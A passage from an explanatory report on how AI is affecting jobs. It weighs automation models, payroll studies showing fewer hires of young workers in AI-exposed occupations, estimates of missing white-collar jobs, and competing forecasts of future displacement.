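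That is too high, because the formula uses the saving in cost. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour saves 64 percent of the time, which gives a gain of about 7 percent. The new calculation also drops the 23 percent, on the grounds that computing costs almost nothing compared with wages. Putting it back lowers the gain to 1.7 percent. The right share is probably in between, since computing has become much cheaper but people still have to review the work. The 19.9 percent is also out of date. It comes from a 2023 judgement of what language models could speed up, long before agents could finish a week's work.

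The formula adds up savings on existing tasks, so it covers workers who get faster but not a system that fills a role. Even with better inputs, it would not test the strong claim.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. If the hardest human task needs a limited amount of computing, machines eventually do everything, but if there is no upper limit, people always keep some tasks.

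In the model, automation first raises wages, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and later lowers them. Once machines can do the last task, wages collapse until labour earns no more than the machines that could replace it. In the earlier cost example, four hours of matching payments cost $20 in computing. If that work needed no review or repairs, nobody would pay an accountant more than $5 an hour to do it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's overview of the scenarios, adds that wages can fall even if some tasks stay human forever. Investment in equipment that makes people more productive raises wages, but automation can advance faster than that investment.

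In Korinek and Suh's model, a task is hard to automate only if it takes a lot of computing. Applying what the warehouse means by "nearly done" takes hardly any computing, but learning it requires being there. People could keep doing such tasks for longer than the model implies, unless AI agents learn on the job.

Other economists reply that automation has always created new human tasks as well as removing old ones. In Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work, either effect can outweigh the other. This describes the past well, but partly because people could learn a new task before anyone had built a machine for it. The first app developers had no large record of app development to learn from, and today's AI would struggle to learn a task that way. An agent that learned from a few examples could take up new tasks as early as people do. Automation would then create new human tasks mainly where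 customers want a person or the law requires one, as in testifying to Congress.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Payroll records give the most detailed picture so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the August update of a Stanford study, uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. This is strong evidence against widespread replacement of workers by mid-2026.

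Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both groups had started at 100, they would now be at about 89 and 110, a difference the researchers describe as a 19 percent shortfall. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The affected group makes up less than 6 percent of the sample, so the missing jobs amount to about 1 percent of the total.

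Companies produced the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The declines in employment are concentrated where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which books and courses can teach, with those that rely on tacit knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in codified-knowledge occupations and faster for experienced workers in tacit-knowledge ones. This pattern fits Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI to a clever new hire, who competes with other new hires but not with people who know the job. If agents began to learn on the job, a gap should open among 40-year-olds as well. The evidence is only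 suggestive, because the result for codified knowledge disappears when the researchers account for education, although the one for tacit knowledge does not. Experienced workers may instead be safe because companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff.

### Whether AI is the cause

The researchers tested several other explanations. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

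| What the comparison accounts for | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not clearly different from zero |

Rising interest rates seem unlikely to explain the gap, although they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They hit construction hardest, and construction is barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic explains little, because the gap remains when the analysis excludes those companies or all computer occupations.

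Education is harder to rule out. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so the gap might reflect a bad market for graduates, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their studies. But AI might have caused that bad market, since it is best at what people learn from books, and then controlling for education would hide part of AI's effect. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, helps a little because it compares graduates of different subjects. Those with the most exposed degrees saw employment fall by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent at first, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. A general fall in the value of a degree would not by itself explain why these graduates did worse than others.

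The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. Jobs in the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and 13 points of their later relative decline reversed that boom. Another 17 points took them below their 2018 and 2019 levels. Some of the decline happened in 2023 and 2024, when agents could finish only very short tasks, so AI could hardly have filled whole roles. But it could have let existing staff do work that juniors used to do, or led managers to delay hiring.

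National survey data show a gap of about 2 points up to 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's data. But in professional, information and financial services, where many knowledge workers are, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

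Other studies differ on whether AI affects jobs or pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed ones, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer jobs and little change in base pay. The employment findings may differ because averages for whole occupations can hide a fall among young workers. That does not explain why Edlich and Slok found the largest wage losses among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which is an odd pattern if AI is replacing knowledge workers. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Danish records show only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours.

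### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US drew attention in November with a joint report estimating that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). As in the Stanford study, the missing workers are mostly people companies never hired.

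The fall of 700,000 jobs is a count, but the 1.5 million is the gap between the actual total of about 31.9 million jobs and the 33.4 million projected from the trend. If growth had slowed by just 0.3 percentage points a year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, nearly half of that gap would disappear. The decline also began only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, too early for many companies to have replaced anyone with it. The report itself names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Another is moving work abroad, as the World Economic Forum (2025) notes that US firms are expanding in India, where skilled staff cost much less.

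A comparison within the report is more telling. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This difference points to AI as a cause, but it is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

If Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is arriving, remote jobs should be the first to disappear, because an agent can already receive work in the same form as a remote employee. Gregor Schubert of UCLA studied job postings from 2010 to 2024. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* reports that after ChatGPT's release, remote postings fell by about 19 percent at companies with many jobs that AI could do, and hardly changed at other companies. This comparison helps to rule out a general retreat from remote work as the cause,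 but the companies with many such jobs, such as software firms, may also have been the ones calling people back to the office. Remote postings can also fall without any loss of jobs, as when a company starts advertising an accounting job as office-based but employs just as many accountants. The data end in 2024, before agents could do much of a remote worker's job.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, since the gap is widest where people use AI to automate work and several obvious alternative explanations don't account for it. None of these studies shows an AI system filling a role on its own, let alone learning one on the job.

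### Forecasts that count different things

Forecasts of job losses seem to contradict each other partly because they count different things. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The headline omits "entry-level" and replaces "disrupt" with "wipe out". If a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, half of those would be 10 percent of all white-collar jobs, and a disrupted job may still exist. Amodei gave a similar warning in 2025, and the first years of that forecast have passed without losses on this scale.

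Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the US job market, each with a different level of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline from the scenario in which that share of jobs disappears within four years. This scenario shows what could happen under certain assumptions, and is best read alongside the other two.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked about ability instead of jobs, specifically when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, in 2047. These dates are for the last occupation in which AI reaches that level, so AI could replace most accountants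 many years earlier. Replacement could also come later, because the forecasts exclude the possibility that the milestone takes longer than this century, and companies would need time to adopt the technology. The panel answered in April and May, before the progress in mathematics that helped to change Patel's forecast.

Two other forecasts suggest that new jobs could outnumber those lost. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 large employers worldwide and projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030, from all causes, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. They think the economy could create more jobs over the next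 decade than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of those 11 million workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

| Forecast | What it counts | Does it assume AI that learns on the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | Not explicitly. His examples, such as summarising documents, do not need it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | In effect, because top professionals have years of experience |
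| World Economic Forum | Jobs created and displaced, from all causes | No. It relies on employers' expectations |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Workers who may need a new occupation | Not explicitly. The range depends on how fast companies adopt automation and how it affects demand for labour |
| Patel, 2025 | White-collar jobs lost if AI progress stopped | No. It assumes AI that cannot |

Several of these predictions could come true together. Companies could stop hiring for half of their entry-level office jobs by 2031 while total employment grows, and AI could still fall short of the best professionals in some occupations until 2050. In that case, AI agents would have badly damaged young people's careers without learning the work of any particular company.
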